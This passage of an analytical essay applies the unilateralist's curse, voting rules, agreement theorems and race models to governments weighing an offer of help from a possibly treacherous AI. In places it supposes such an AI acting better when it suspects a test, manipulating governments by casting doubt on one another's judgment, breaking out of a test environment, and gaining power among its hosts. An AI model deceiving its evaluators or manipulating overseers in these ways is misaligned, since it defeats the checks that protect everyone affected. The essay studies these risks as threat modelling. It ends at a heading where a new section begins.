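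Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) later found, however, that companies' bids for federal leases were close to what the rational model predicts. Some companies may even have been too cautious. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) shows that fear of the curse can keep bidders from bidding at all, so that some worthwhile tracts go unsold. Similarly, every faction might refuse an AI's help when accepting it would have been safe.

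Oil companies bid on many tracts, and after drilling they found out how much oil was there. Governments judging an AI would lack these advantages. Even so, the companies' skill might not have carried over to a new kind of decision. The construction managers who did no better than students in the laboratory avoid ruin in their own business. Thaler describes the experimenters' explanation that the managers rely on rules of thumb from that business, such as a standard markup, without understanding why the markup should grow with the number of bidders. No government has a comparable rule of thumb for offers from a distrusted AI.

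High stakes alone may not make governments think carefully enough to avoid the winner's curse. Thaler and Imas reviewed decades of follow-up work on the curse and other departures from rational choice, and reran many of the experiments. In Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*, they write that they know of no laboratory finding that disappeared simply because the stakes were higher or the setting was real. Their claim is about the field in general, and they add that the size of an effect can vary a lot between settings. The record on oil leases fits both points, since the mistake is easy to produce in a laboratory but firms with practice and feedback seem to have mostly learned to avoid it.

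### Juries

Jury experiments give a more favourable picture of people's reasoning. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote affects the outcome only when everyone else votes to convict. A juror who privately leans towards innocence should then sometimes vote to convict anyway, because in that case all the others have seen reasons to think the defendant guilty. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this in the laboratory in 2000 and found that individuals voted roughly as the theory predicts, though the theory was worse at predicting the decisions of whole groups.

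So people can sometimes act as if their vote were decisive. But a unanimous jury is the reverse of the situation where factions judge an AI's offer, because any one juror can block a conviction, while any one faction is enough to accept the offer. A juror who goes along with the imagined majority is also siding with others, whereas a faction that follows the rule must give up something it wants because of refusals it may never see.

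### A direct test of the unilateralist's curse

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the curse in *It Only Takes One*, using eight experiments in which any one of several people could impose an event on everyone. The people had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. Some experiments put hypothetical scenarios to professionals, including elected policymakers and doctors, and others were games.

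In one game, a prize was equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opened box A unless at least one member chose to open B. Each member got a private hint about which box held the prize and was told the chance that the hint was right, from 51% to 100%. Members had to say in advance how reliable a hint pointing to B must be for them to choose B. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt this game as a computer simulation and fitted its players to Lewis and colleagues' data.

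In the fitted version, people require a reliability of about 76%, which hardly changes with group size. The table compares this with the equilibrium requirement, which comes from the same reasoning as the bar for an AI's offer. The last two columns show how often the group would wrongly open B if everyone used the requirement.

| Group size | Reliability people require | Reliability required in equilibrium | Wrongly opens B, people | Wrongly opens B, equilibrium |
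|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% | 45% | 12% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% | 93% | 6% |

People are about as cautious as they should be in a group of three, but they are hardly more cautious in a group of fifty, where they should be. The true results would be somewhat worse than the table suggests, because people's requirements vary a lot around the average and the least demanding members cause most of the mistakes. When the prize was $1 instead of one cent, the simulated players were only a little more careful, requiring about 4 percentage points more.

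These figures come from a simplified reconstruction of one experiment, in which strangers played for small sums. But bidders in the auctions also managed in small groups and failed in larger ones. Both results suggest that governments would underestimate how much caution they need when there are eleven or twenty factions, even if they understood that they needed some.

The rule also works badly if only some factions follow it. If all eleven use the bar of 1.56, at least one wrongly accepts an offer with a true value of −1 about 6% of the time. If one of them instead accepts any positive estimate, that rises to 20%, and if five do, it rises to 59%. The others can't make up for this by raising their own bar, because refusing an offer doesn't stop another faction from accepting it.

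## Deciding together: pooled evidence, votes, vetoes and deference

The factions could avoid depending on the least careful of them by deciding together whether anyone should accept the AI's help. Suppose they all want the same outcome, disagree only about how dangerous the AI is, and will keep to whatever they decide. Even then, some decision rules leave the curse in place, while others reverse it by making the factions turn down help they should accept.

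### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for situations where several people are trying to serve the common good and any one of them could act alone. Each should become less likely to act alone, enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. The principle also applies when any one person can block an action. It doesn't prescribe a method, but they describe three.

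The most obvious remedy is deliberation, in which the factions share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. A faction can also treat the others' disagreement as evidence and adjust its belief, as it does when it imagines that all the others have refused. Or it can keep its belief but leave the decision to the group or to one member. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this last approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". A government that has concluded that an AI is safe can go on saying so, as long as it doesn't accept the offer while the group is against it.

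Deliberation has practical limits even among friendly factions. It takes time, the factions may not know who else has received the offer, and some evidence is dangerous to share. For example, a report on how an AI broke out of its test environment might help someone else release one.

Asking others to look for mistakes can still help a lot. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* is a blog post about groups that campaign on behalf of AI systems that may deserve moral concern. It imagines ten organisations that each misjudge a tricky decision 10% of the time, so the chance that all ten get it right is only 35%. If criticism from their own staff and from the other organisations cuts each one's error rate to 3%, that chance rises to 74% by the post's calculation. The 3% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but the same arithmetic applies to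 governments judging an AI.

### Why honest estimates should converge

If the factions told each other their estimates, it might seem irrational for them to keep disagreeing. The economist Robert Aumann proved a version of this in 1976. Under his agreement theorem, two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update them correctly on different evidence must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. As the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) explains, such people can disagree for a while before their disagreement becomes common knowledge.

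The theorem doesn't require the parties to share their evidence. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or treacherous, and two governments each have a private report that is right 75% of the time. The one with a favourable report puts the chance of treachery at 25%, and the one with an unfavourable report puts it at 75%. When they exchange only these numbers, each can work out what the other's report was. The reports cancel out, so both governments move to 50%.

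Agreement can also take several exchanges. Suppose there are nine equally likely accounts of how the AI works, and it is treacherous only under accounts 3 and 4. Account 1 is correct. Government A's tests show only which of three groups contains the correct account: 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Government B's tests do the same for the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9. Each government knows what the other's tests can distinguish.

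1. A has narrowed the accounts to 1–3, so it puts the chance of treachery at 1/3. B has narrowed them to 1–4, so it puts the chance at 1/2.
2. A announces 1/3. This rules out accounts 7–9, but B had already excluded those, so B stays at 1/2.
3. B announces 1/2. This rules out everything above 4, but A had already excluded that, so A stays at 1/3.
4. A announces 1/3 again. If account 4 were correct, A would by now be certain of treachery. B can therefore exclude account 4, and it moves to 1/3.

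B changes its mind after hearing the same number twice. Both governments end at 1/3 even though the AI is safe, so agreeing doesn't make them right.

Such conversations needn't be long. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that two people with a common prior need to exchange only about 1/ε² bits to agree to within ε with high probability, however much each of them knows. For agreement to within one percentage point, that is about 10,000 bits, or less than a page of text, though the formula leaves out a constant factor. The result extends to larger groups. Aaronson had initially suspected that these conversations might take absurdly long, which would have explained why real people disagree.

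The theorem also does not depend on perfect common knowledge, which real people never have. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) proved in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* that people whose estimates are nearly common knowledge must nearly agree. They also cover people who communicate through noisy messages.

### Why real disputes outlast the theorem

All of these results assume a common prior, and governments judging an unprecedented AI are unlikely to have one. Suppose one government initially gives the AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another gives it 7%. They share all their evidence and agree that it triples the odds of catastrophe. The first government now puts the risk at 2.9% and the second at 18%. With a threshold of 3%, the first still accepts the AI and the second still refuses it. Evidence that both interpret the same way shifts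 their log-odds equally, so it can't close the gap they started with.

Aaronson lists many other ways people fall short of the theorem's conditions. They discard evidence they dislike, argue for sport, or don't believe that others are being candid. But he thinks the main obstacle is differing priors. He also describes an argument that people should distrust their own priors, because these came from accidents such as genes and upbringing, and different accidents could have produced the opposite priors. A government could distrust the traditions of its intelligence service for the same reason. That might make the government humbler, but it still wouldn't know which prior to use instead.

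One consequence of the theorem shows how far people are from meeting its conditions. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If they had a common prior, Alice should expect Bob to move, on average, to 90% after hearing her estimate. Few diplomats would expect a foreign government to change its view that much after hearing theirs. In the forecasting tournament of 2022, months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

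Deliberation is most useful when the factions disagree because they have seen different test results. If they disagree because they started from different assumptions about AI, they need a way to decide without reaching agreement.

### What each rule is worth

Bostrom and colleagues compare several such rules by simulating five agents. If any agent acts, all five get the true value of the initiative, and otherwise they get nothing. The table gives the average payoff as a share of what the agents would get if they knew the true value. True values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors in the agents' estimates are independent and also have variance 1.

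| Rule for five agents | Share of the best possible payoff |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 53% |
| One arbitrary agent decides for all | 71% |
| Each acts alone but uses the best common bar | 83% |
| Majority vote | 88% |
| They average their estimates and act on the result | 91% |

Sandberg (2012), who co-wrote the paper, gave the same ranking in a message to a mailing list. He roughly estimated that replacing naive agents with a single decider halves the losses, using the common bar halves them again, and voting halves them a third time. The exact reductions are smaller than he estimated, but his ranking is correct.

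Voting does almost as well as pooling evidence because the agents' errors largely cancel out, even though each agent reports only a yes or a no. This could matter to governments, which might be willing to vote on whether to trust an AI without revealing the intelligence behind their votes.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the single decider with a deliberately silly rule that lets the tallest person able to act decide for everyone. Governments could similarly let the country that comes first in the alphabet decide. This removes the curse because the most optimistic judge no longer settles the outcome, but it also ignores everyone else's judgment, and few governments would agree to it. Baldava reports that Lewis and colleagues suggest the milder remedy of limiting how many people can act alone.

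Agents who can't communicate could try to guess how a majority would vote, and act only if they expect a yes. Bostrom and colleagues propose this rule but don't include it in their simulations. How well it works depends on what each agent knows about the others. If all five could predict every vote, they would do as well as with a real vote. But if each has only its own estimate and a prior mean of 0, an agent with a positive estimate should guess that most of the others have positive estimates too, so it acts, and the group is back at 53%. The rule helps only if the most optimistic agents can tell that they are unusual. A government could learn this by hearing other governments voice doubts in public, but not if it has heard only from the AI.

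### Eleven factions and the reverse curse

The next table shows how often the group accepts the AI's offer under similar rules in the original eleven-faction example, at four levels of true risk. The threshold is 3%, so accepting is right at 1% and 2% and wrong at 5% and 10%.

| Who must be willing | True risk 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one faction | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 98% | 69% |
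| One faction chosen arbitrarily | 87% | 66% | 30% | 10% |
| Six of eleven (a majority) | 99.9% | 87% | 8% | 0.03% |
| Nine of eleven | 83% | 22% | 0.05% | almost never |
| All eleven | 21% | 1% | almost never | almost never |

A majority vote is nearly always right when the true risk is 1% or 10%, and it makes most of its mistakes when the risk is close to the threshold, where mistakes matter least. The group accepts almost everything, good or bad, if any one faction can accept, and refuses almost everything if all eleven must agree.

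The last rule gives each faction a veto, so the most pessimistic faction decides. When the true risk is 1%, the highest of eleven estimates is typically about 4.7%, well above the threshold. One faction may block help that the other ten correctly judge worth having. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and it also gets worse as the group grows. Twenty factions would all accept the 1% risk only 6% of the time.

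Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because one member can block an action that all the others support. In their mythological example, the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, but others may reflect a different judgment of the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would obstruct peace talks.

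We can compare the two curses using the factions' earlier stakes, where the AI's help is worth 3 and a catastrophe is a loss of 100. Accepting then gains 2 on average if the true risk is 1% and loses 7 if it is 10%. Suppose the AI is equally likely to carry either risk. If any faction can accept on its own, the average result is a loss of 1.4. Under unanimity it is a gain of 0.2, and under majority rule it is a gain of 1.0, which is almost the best possible. Refusing every offer would give 0, so with these stakes a complete ban is better than leaving each faction free to accept, and only slightly worse than giving every faction a veto.

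The threshold already reflects how bad a catastrophe would be, so factions don't also need to demand unanimity on the grounds that a catastrophe can't be undone. Factions that think a catastrophe would be twice as bad can halve the threshold to 1.5% and keep majority rule. They would then accept an AI with a true risk of 5% only about 0.04% of the time, and one with a true risk of 1% about 87% of the time. Requiring nine votes at the original threshold has much the same effect. Both approaches reject far fewer acceptable AIs than a veto does.

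The factions would also have to limit how often they vote. If they vote three times on an AI with a true risk of 5%, and each faction makes a new, independent error each time, the chance that a majority trusts the AI at least once is 21%, compared with 8% for a single vote.

### Condorcet's theorem and what voters share

Majority voting works in these examples because of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a group votes on a question with a right and a wrong answer, each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, then the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. When the true risk is 10%, each of the eleven factions is right about 90% of the time, and a majority is right 99.97% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* uses the theorem to explain why a vote beats even perfectly rational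 agents who act alone.

The theorem reverses when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the AI behaves better when it suspects a test, and this lowers every faction's estimate of the risk by one unit of log-odds. If the true risk is 5%, a single faction now wrongly accepts the AI 68% of the time, and a majority does so 90% of the time. Adding voters would push the majority's error rate towards 100%.

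A majority can still do well when votes are somewhat correlated, and voters need only be right more than half the time on average, according to proofs that Bostrom and colleagues cite in a note to their 2013 version. But correlation can leave a large group little more reliable than a small one. Suppose eight of the eleven governments belong to an alliance and all adopt the same assessment of the AI, and the other three make their own. The alliance's assessment then decides the vote, and the group wrongly accepts the 10% risk about 10% of the time instead of 0.03%. If the alliance had only one vote, and three of the four votes were needed to accept, the figure would be about 0.4%.

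To benefit from having many judges, a group should have its members assess the AI separately, with different tests and advisers, before they discuss it. If they deliberate too early, their votes could all reflect one shared opinion.

Joint decisions may also make each judge less careful. Lewis and colleagues found that people sometimes decline to act alone because they don't want sole responsibility for an unexpectedly bad outcome. This reluctance usually isn't enough to prevent the curse, but it reduces the effect when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high. A government that votes with five others to accept an AI can share the blame with them, so it may feel less reluctant. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't test voting.

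### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting rule gives a vote to everyone able to undertake the initiative. These agents are often easy to identify, but limiting the vote to them can skew the result, because some agents are unable to act only because they thought the initiative was a bad idea and never prepared for it. Suppose seven of eleven governments think an AI is too dangerous to accept, so four of those seven never built the data centres it would need. The governments able to host it would then vote four to three to accept it.

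There is also a moral objection to letting only those who could act vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could undertake an initiative. Two are in favour, so a vote among the three would approve it, even though nearly all of the millions of people affected are against it. A catastrophe caused by an AI would affect everyone, which is a strong argument for giving a say to countries that could never host one.

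Adding voters who know less can make the decision worse. Some of the relevant evidence may be too dangerous to publish, as in a hypothetical case where a few experts know how to make HIV spread through the air. The public can't vote on whether to release this knowledge without first receiving it, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts could imagine how a well-informed public would vote. Governments could do the same with secret test results, but nobody could check whether they had guessed correctly. A panel of inspectors from non-host countries, with access to the secret evidence, seems better.

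A country might also want a vote while intending to accept the AI whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding it because, unlike the others, it isn't giving up any of its freedom to decide. Excluding it would also give countries a reason to commit to the result in advance.

### A moratorium that held

In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

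Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of people creating a procedure for a decision that no existing institution covered. The biologists decided by consensus, which in principle gives every objector something like a veto, yet the research went ahead. One likely reason is that they could meet an objection by attaching a condition to an experiment instead of abandoning it. The moratorium was also temporary, so someone who thought the fears exaggerated would lose only months of work.

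Factions could try something similar with an AI. They could all refuse its help for a fixed period, assess it separately, and then meet to decide which tasks it might do and under what supervision. The analogy is weaker in two respects. Unlike bacteria, an AI might behave better because someone is studying it, so a cautious experiment may not show what would happen in a riskier one. And a few months' delay does a laboratory little harm, but it may be ruinous for a faction that is losing a war, even if that faction agrees with the others about everything else.

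Less formal arrangements can also restrain people. After two studies that some thought could help to develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals made a non-binding agreement to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice about publishing them. Where suitable laws or customs already exist, Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to them, but they warn that national law may only shift the problem to the level of countries. If each country's law decides whether an AI may operate there, the country that trusts the AI most is the most likely to allow it.

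### The case for acting alone

The most common objection to the principle of conformity is that progress has often depended on people who ignored it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves in the 2013 version of their paper. They concede that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and they call this embarrassing for their argument.

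Hornbein (2020) takes the objection further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that many forces already hold people back from acting alone, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things. A general principle of conformity would add to these forces and slow progress everywhere. Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, but he thinks people widely understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals acting alone add little to them. He thinks people who want to stop something should argue about the specific harm it would do.

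Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the ones who did damage. Humanity may also have been lucky. Many independent, unwise gambles would be unlikely to keep paying off, but the 2013 version points out that the gambles of science may all have been part of one large bet on innovation, which happened to succeed. Or the curse may have been useful because it offset excessive deference to authority. In that case, the principle would have done harm in the past but could do good wherever this deference has faded.

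That last reply depends on whether something else already makes people too reluctant to act, which can vary from one decision to the next. Hornbein is probably right that something often does. But it is hard to argue that the governments in the AI Futures Project's scenario are too timid, since more than a dozen host Agent-4 despite the threat of American sanctions.

Hornbein's examples of beneficial unilateralists also differ from a faction accepting an AI. Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands, which would have done little harm if he had been wrong, and others could check his results. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman saved people from persecution and slavery, so they did not share an aim with their opponents. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, acted alone to prevent an irreversible step, rather than to take one, when he dismissed a warning of an American missile attack in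 1983 as a false alarm.

According to the post on digital minds, letting people act alone can be good when the harm is minor and easy to reverse, or when the person who acts bears the harm and everyone shares the benefits. When a faction accepts a dangerous AI, neither condition holds, because the harm may be permanent and falls on everyone.

Commenters on Hornbein's post disagreed about whether history is still a good guide. One argued that technology increasingly has global and irreversible effects. Another replied that every age could have said the same, and that earlier upheavals had not turned out very badly for humanity. But a good track record is weak evidence about gambles that could end humanity, because no one would be left to observe a loss. Past successes with smaller risks therefore can't settle whether accepting an AI's help is such a gamble.

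### Ellsberg and other leakers

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do harm. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that he could have imagined a wider vote, including members of the public who would have wanted to know. A commenter on Hornbein's post answers instead that many of those who kept the secret had taken part in what the papers exposed, so they may not have been judging the common good at all. This seems the better reply, because the insiders' possible bias, and not just their small number, explains why the vote should be wider in this case.

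Leaking a document about an AI also differs from accepting the AI's help, because the other factions can still decide what to do after a leak. A leak can give them evidence they lack, as in the scenario, where a leaked memo first raises the alarm about Agent-4. A faction that accepts the AI's help takes the decision away from the others. Another commenter's advice to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally" allows a faction to leak evidence but not to accept the AI's help on its own.

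However, some leaks are irreversible and dangerous. In 1979 *The Progressive* magazine published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments are thought to have known. Its staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that this harm outweighed the risk of helping other countries build the weapon. A leak that explained how to run a dangerous AI would be closer to this case than to Ellsberg's.

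Conformity can also benefit a group at society's expense. The 2013 paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss follows his own judgment and the cartel falls apart. Likewise, a group of powerful states might jointly refuse an AI and call this prudence, when the refusal mainly protects their lead over everyone else. That is a reason to ask whose interests a joint decision serves, but it doesn't make the AI any safer for a state that goes against the group.

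### When existing safeguards are enough

*Against Multilateralism* (2019) objects that requiring everyone's agreement makes every action slower and riskier to plan, including harmless ones, whereas laws burden only the actions they forbid. This is a good reason not to hold an international vote on every use of AI. It is less persuasive for a single offer that could lead to catastrophe, where delay does little harm compared with a mistake and punishment afterwards may be impossible. A law that forbade hosting certain AIs could still combine consensus with the narrower burden of a law, since the factions would need to agree only once, when they wrote it.

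Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that society often manages the problem without anyone having to think about it. One city seems unlikely to start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because international negotiations exist to deal with such disputes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on to the next stage, because many later tests exist to catch the dangers. Markets also benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think will fail.

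Armstrong argues that the curse matters most where such protections are missing, which he says happens with small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies. Extreme harms are rare, so institutions have little practice with them, and people who rely on different models will reach very different estimates. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

His malaria example suggests that an AI's offer would be less dangerous if a faction accepted help with one harmless task, and went further only after other factions had examined the results and agreed. The hosts of Agent-4 also begin with low-stakes tasks, but each decides alone when to trust it with more. A drug company can't approve its own drug, and a drug that looked promising in the laboratory can still fail in later trials. For an AI, later stages offer the same protection only if someone other than the host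 can halt the process and the AI can't gain enough power early on to make stopping it impossible.

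## When the factions are rivals: incentives to accept and agreements to refuse

An agreement to refuse an AI's help restrains a faction only if that faction would rather keep it than break it. Rivals may prefer to break it because the faction that accepts the help keeps most of the benefit. Better evidence about the AI may not stop them.

### Optimistic, desperate or indifferent to others

Rivals can have different acceptance thresholds because they can differ in what they would gain from the help and what they would lose in a catastrophe. With a benefit of 3 and a loss of 100, the threshold is 3%. If a faction is already losing a war and a catastrophe would cost it only 25 more, its threshold is 12%, so it accepts a risk that it correctly puts at 10%. On average, it gains 0.5 (3 minus 10% of 25), while each faction that still has 100 to lose is worse off by 10.

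Concern for others can matter even more. Suppose the help is worth 33 to one faction, and each of eleven factions would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The faction's threshold is 33% if it counts only its own loss, but 3% (33/1,100) if it counts everyone's.

An outsider sees only that a faction has accepted. Suppose the true risk is 10%, half of all factions have a threshold of 3% and the other half 12%, and their errors are as large as in the original eleven-faction example. Low-threshold factions then accept 10% of the time and high-threshold factions 58% of the time, so about 85% of the factions that accept have the high threshold. The estimates of these high-threshold factions are still too low, at around 5.4%, because those that overestimated the danger were less likely to accept. But all of them would also have accepted if they had known the true risk. An outsider who discovers that a host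 underestimated the danger therefore can't conclude that this is why it accepted.

The outsider might learn more by changing the faction's situation. A government that gives up the AI after seeing new test results was probably too optimistic, and one that gives it up after receiving aid from elsewhere was probably desperate. If neither makes a difference, it may not care about the other factions. These signs aren't conclusive, since a selfish government would also take the aid.

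### When a rival may accept first

A faction's threshold also rises if it expects a rival to accept. Suppose one acceptance is enough to expose everyone to the full risk *r*, and a faction thinks there is a probability *q* that someone else will accept whatever it does. Accepting is worth *B* − *rL* to the faction. Refusing is worth −*qrL*, because the danger may come anyway. The faction should therefore accept if *r* is below

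*B* / ((1 − *q*) × *L*)

With a benefit of 3 and a loss of 100, this is 3% if the faction is sure that the others will refuse, 6% if it thinks there is an even chance that another will accept, and 30% if it is 90% sure that another will. When the factions shared an aim, one faction's acceptance gave the others no reason to follow, because everyone gained equally whoever accepted. Rivals do have a reason to follow, because each gets the benefit only if it accepts too.

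Ordinary errors are enough to start this reasoning. If the true risk is 10% and ten factions each have a threshold of 3%, there is a 65% chance that at least one wrongly accepts. An eleventh faction that knows this should raise its threshold to about 8.6%. If all eleven do the same, each accepts 44% of the time and at least one almost certainly accepts, which justifies an even higher threshold. Factions that would all have refused if they had trusted one another's judgment can all end up accepting. An AI that wants to be accepted could therefore try to convince each faction that the others are unreliable, without saying anything about its own safety.

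### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning to its limit. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. *V* is the value of the AI if it is safe, *π* is the probability that it is safe, *I* is the cost of deploying it, and *D* is what each state loses in a catastrophe. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share *S* of the prize. Their average payoffs are

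leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A state faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, whether it leads or follows, so leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

The table shows how much the AI has to be worth to pass three tests if *I* is 5, *D* is 1,000, *π* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.

| Test | Formula | Value needed |
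|---|---|---|
| Going first is better than going second | *I* / *π* | 5.6 |
| The leader gains on average, compared with nobody deploying | (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π* | 116.7 |
| The two states together gain on average | (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π* | 227.8 |

If the AI is worth 50, the average payoff is −60 (45 − 100 − 5) for going first and −100 for going second. Each state would therefore rather go first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of AI values between 5.6 and 116.7 the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe ten times worse widens this region, because the upper end rises to about 1,117 while the lower end stays at 5.6.

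A state that was sure its rival would wait should wait too, since 0 is better than −60. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that neither state can be sure of this. One way to derive the result is to reason backwards. If the AI's value is rising, both states expect someone to deploy once it reaches 116.7. Each would rather deploy slightly earlier than come second, so the other has to deploy earlier still, and this continues until the threshold falls to 5.6. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research institute RAND, in which states choose before the race begins. In that study, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. Whether a large catastrophe deters rivals therefore depends a lot on whether they can believe each other's promises to wait.

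Tan also argues that a limited disaster would not by itself slow the race, because learning that *D* is larger would not change the choice to go first. A real disaster might instead convince states that *π* is lower. But even if *π* fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the value at which they race would rise only from 5.6 to 10. A disaster would help mainly by persuading states to change the payoffs.

The model is an imperfect fit for an AI's offer to many factions. It assumes that the winner takes everything, but in the AI Futures Project's scenario, more than a dozen countries host Agent-4 and none comes to dominate the rest. It also assumes that someone will deploy, so a faction can't prevent the danger by refusing. If a faction's refusal would keep the AI out of power, the risk of catastrophe doesn't cancel out when the faction compares accepting with refusing.

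### A faction that thinks it is safer than its rival

Tan then lets each state believe that it would be more careful than its rival. Following now looks worse, because the rival would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. The advantage of going first grows by

*D* × (*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)

which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If *D* is 1,000 and a state puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 85%, the premium is 50, or ten times the cost of deploying. A difference of only half a percentage point is worth 5, which covers the whole cost. The state would then rather go first even with an AI that was worth almost nothing.

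This premium is a different mechanism from the unilateralist's curse, though Tan presents it as a formal version of the curse. The curse selects the most mistaken of several judges, so it depends on errors and gets worse with more judges. Perfect information would remove the curse but not the premium, which can arise between just two states. If the state in the example really is safer, and its rival would otherwise have deployed, going first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10%. Under the curse, the faction that accepts tends to be the least worried about the AI. In Tan's model, by contrast, if two states are equally confident of being the safer one, the state that thinks a catastrophe would be worse has the stronger reason to go first.

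Selection can still inflate the premium. Suppose eleven factions are equally safe, and each estimates its advantage over the others with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The most self-confident faction will on average overestimate its advantage by 3.2 points, which is worth 32 if *D* is 1,000. Testing the AI would not correct this error, because the faction is wrong about itself.

Tan cites several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as examples of this reasoning. Amodei (2026) rejects that description in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that by "Race to the Top" he means a company setting an example that job applicants and customers then press its competitors to follow, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he also argues against stopping development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first,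 which is close to the reasoning Tan describes.

### Why two rivals may be more reckless than eleven

Under the curse, adding factions makes a harmful acceptance more likely. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that when the factions are rivals and there are already at least two, adding more makes it less likely.

In this model, each rival decides how loosely to restrain a technology. Looser restraint makes the rival stronger but raises the risk of a catastrophe that strikes everyone, and the risk depends only on the loosest rival. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a prize. A rival with looseness *x* wins with probability

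*x*<sup>α</sup> / (sum of *x*<sup>α</sup> over all rivals)

where α measures how much strength matters. At α = 0 everyone has the same chance, and at a very high α the strongest almost always wins.

A rival that is stricter than the loosest one can relax to the same level and gain strength without adding danger, so in equilibrium all rivals choose the same level of strictness. The most reckless rival, the one that values winning most relative to its fear of catastrophe, has the strongest motive to go further, so it alone determines whether that level is stable. Complete recklessness is always stable because no rival gains by being careful alone. Polborn therefore focuses on the safest stable level.

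The table shows the chance of catastrophe at that level, assuming that risk rises in proportion to looseness and that, for the most reckless rival, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

| Rivals | Strength matters moderately (α = 3) | Strength matters greatly (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 11 | 3.3% | 34% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 31% |

Polborn's own formula gives lower figures for the larger groups, such as 2.4% and 20% for eleven rivals. But it checks only whether a rival would gain by loosening its restraint slightly. In a large group, a rival can gain by loosening its restraint a lot even if loosening it slightly wouldn't help, because the larger change captures much of the prize at once. The figures in the table account for these larger changes. Extra rivals still reduce the danger, but by much less than Polborn's formula implies.

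Having more rivals reduces a faction's incentive to accept the AI. A faction with a little extra strength is less likely to beat ten opponents than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for that faction however many others it kills.

Several assumptions reverse the curse's prediction. The most important is that everyone knows how the danger grows as restraint loosens, so adding rivals doesn't add anyone with a more mistaken estimate. Another is that the rivals divide one prize, whereas each faction that accepts an AI's help might get the full benefit. The others are that the most reckless rival is no more reckless in a group of eleven than in a group of two, that nobody values winning more than they fear catastrophe, and that the rivals settle on the safest stable level of restraint.

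The assumption that a larger group would contain nobody more reckless is especially doubtful. At α = 3, if the most reckless of eleven rivals values winning three times as much as in the table, the safest stable risk is 8.6%, compared with 6.7% for two rivals. Underestimating the danger would have much the same effect as valuing the prize more. So the advantage of a larger group could disappear if rivals differ in their values or misjudge the AI. Even so, the model is a reason to doubt that cutting eleven factions to two would help much if the remaining two were bitter enemies.

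### Compton's three in a million

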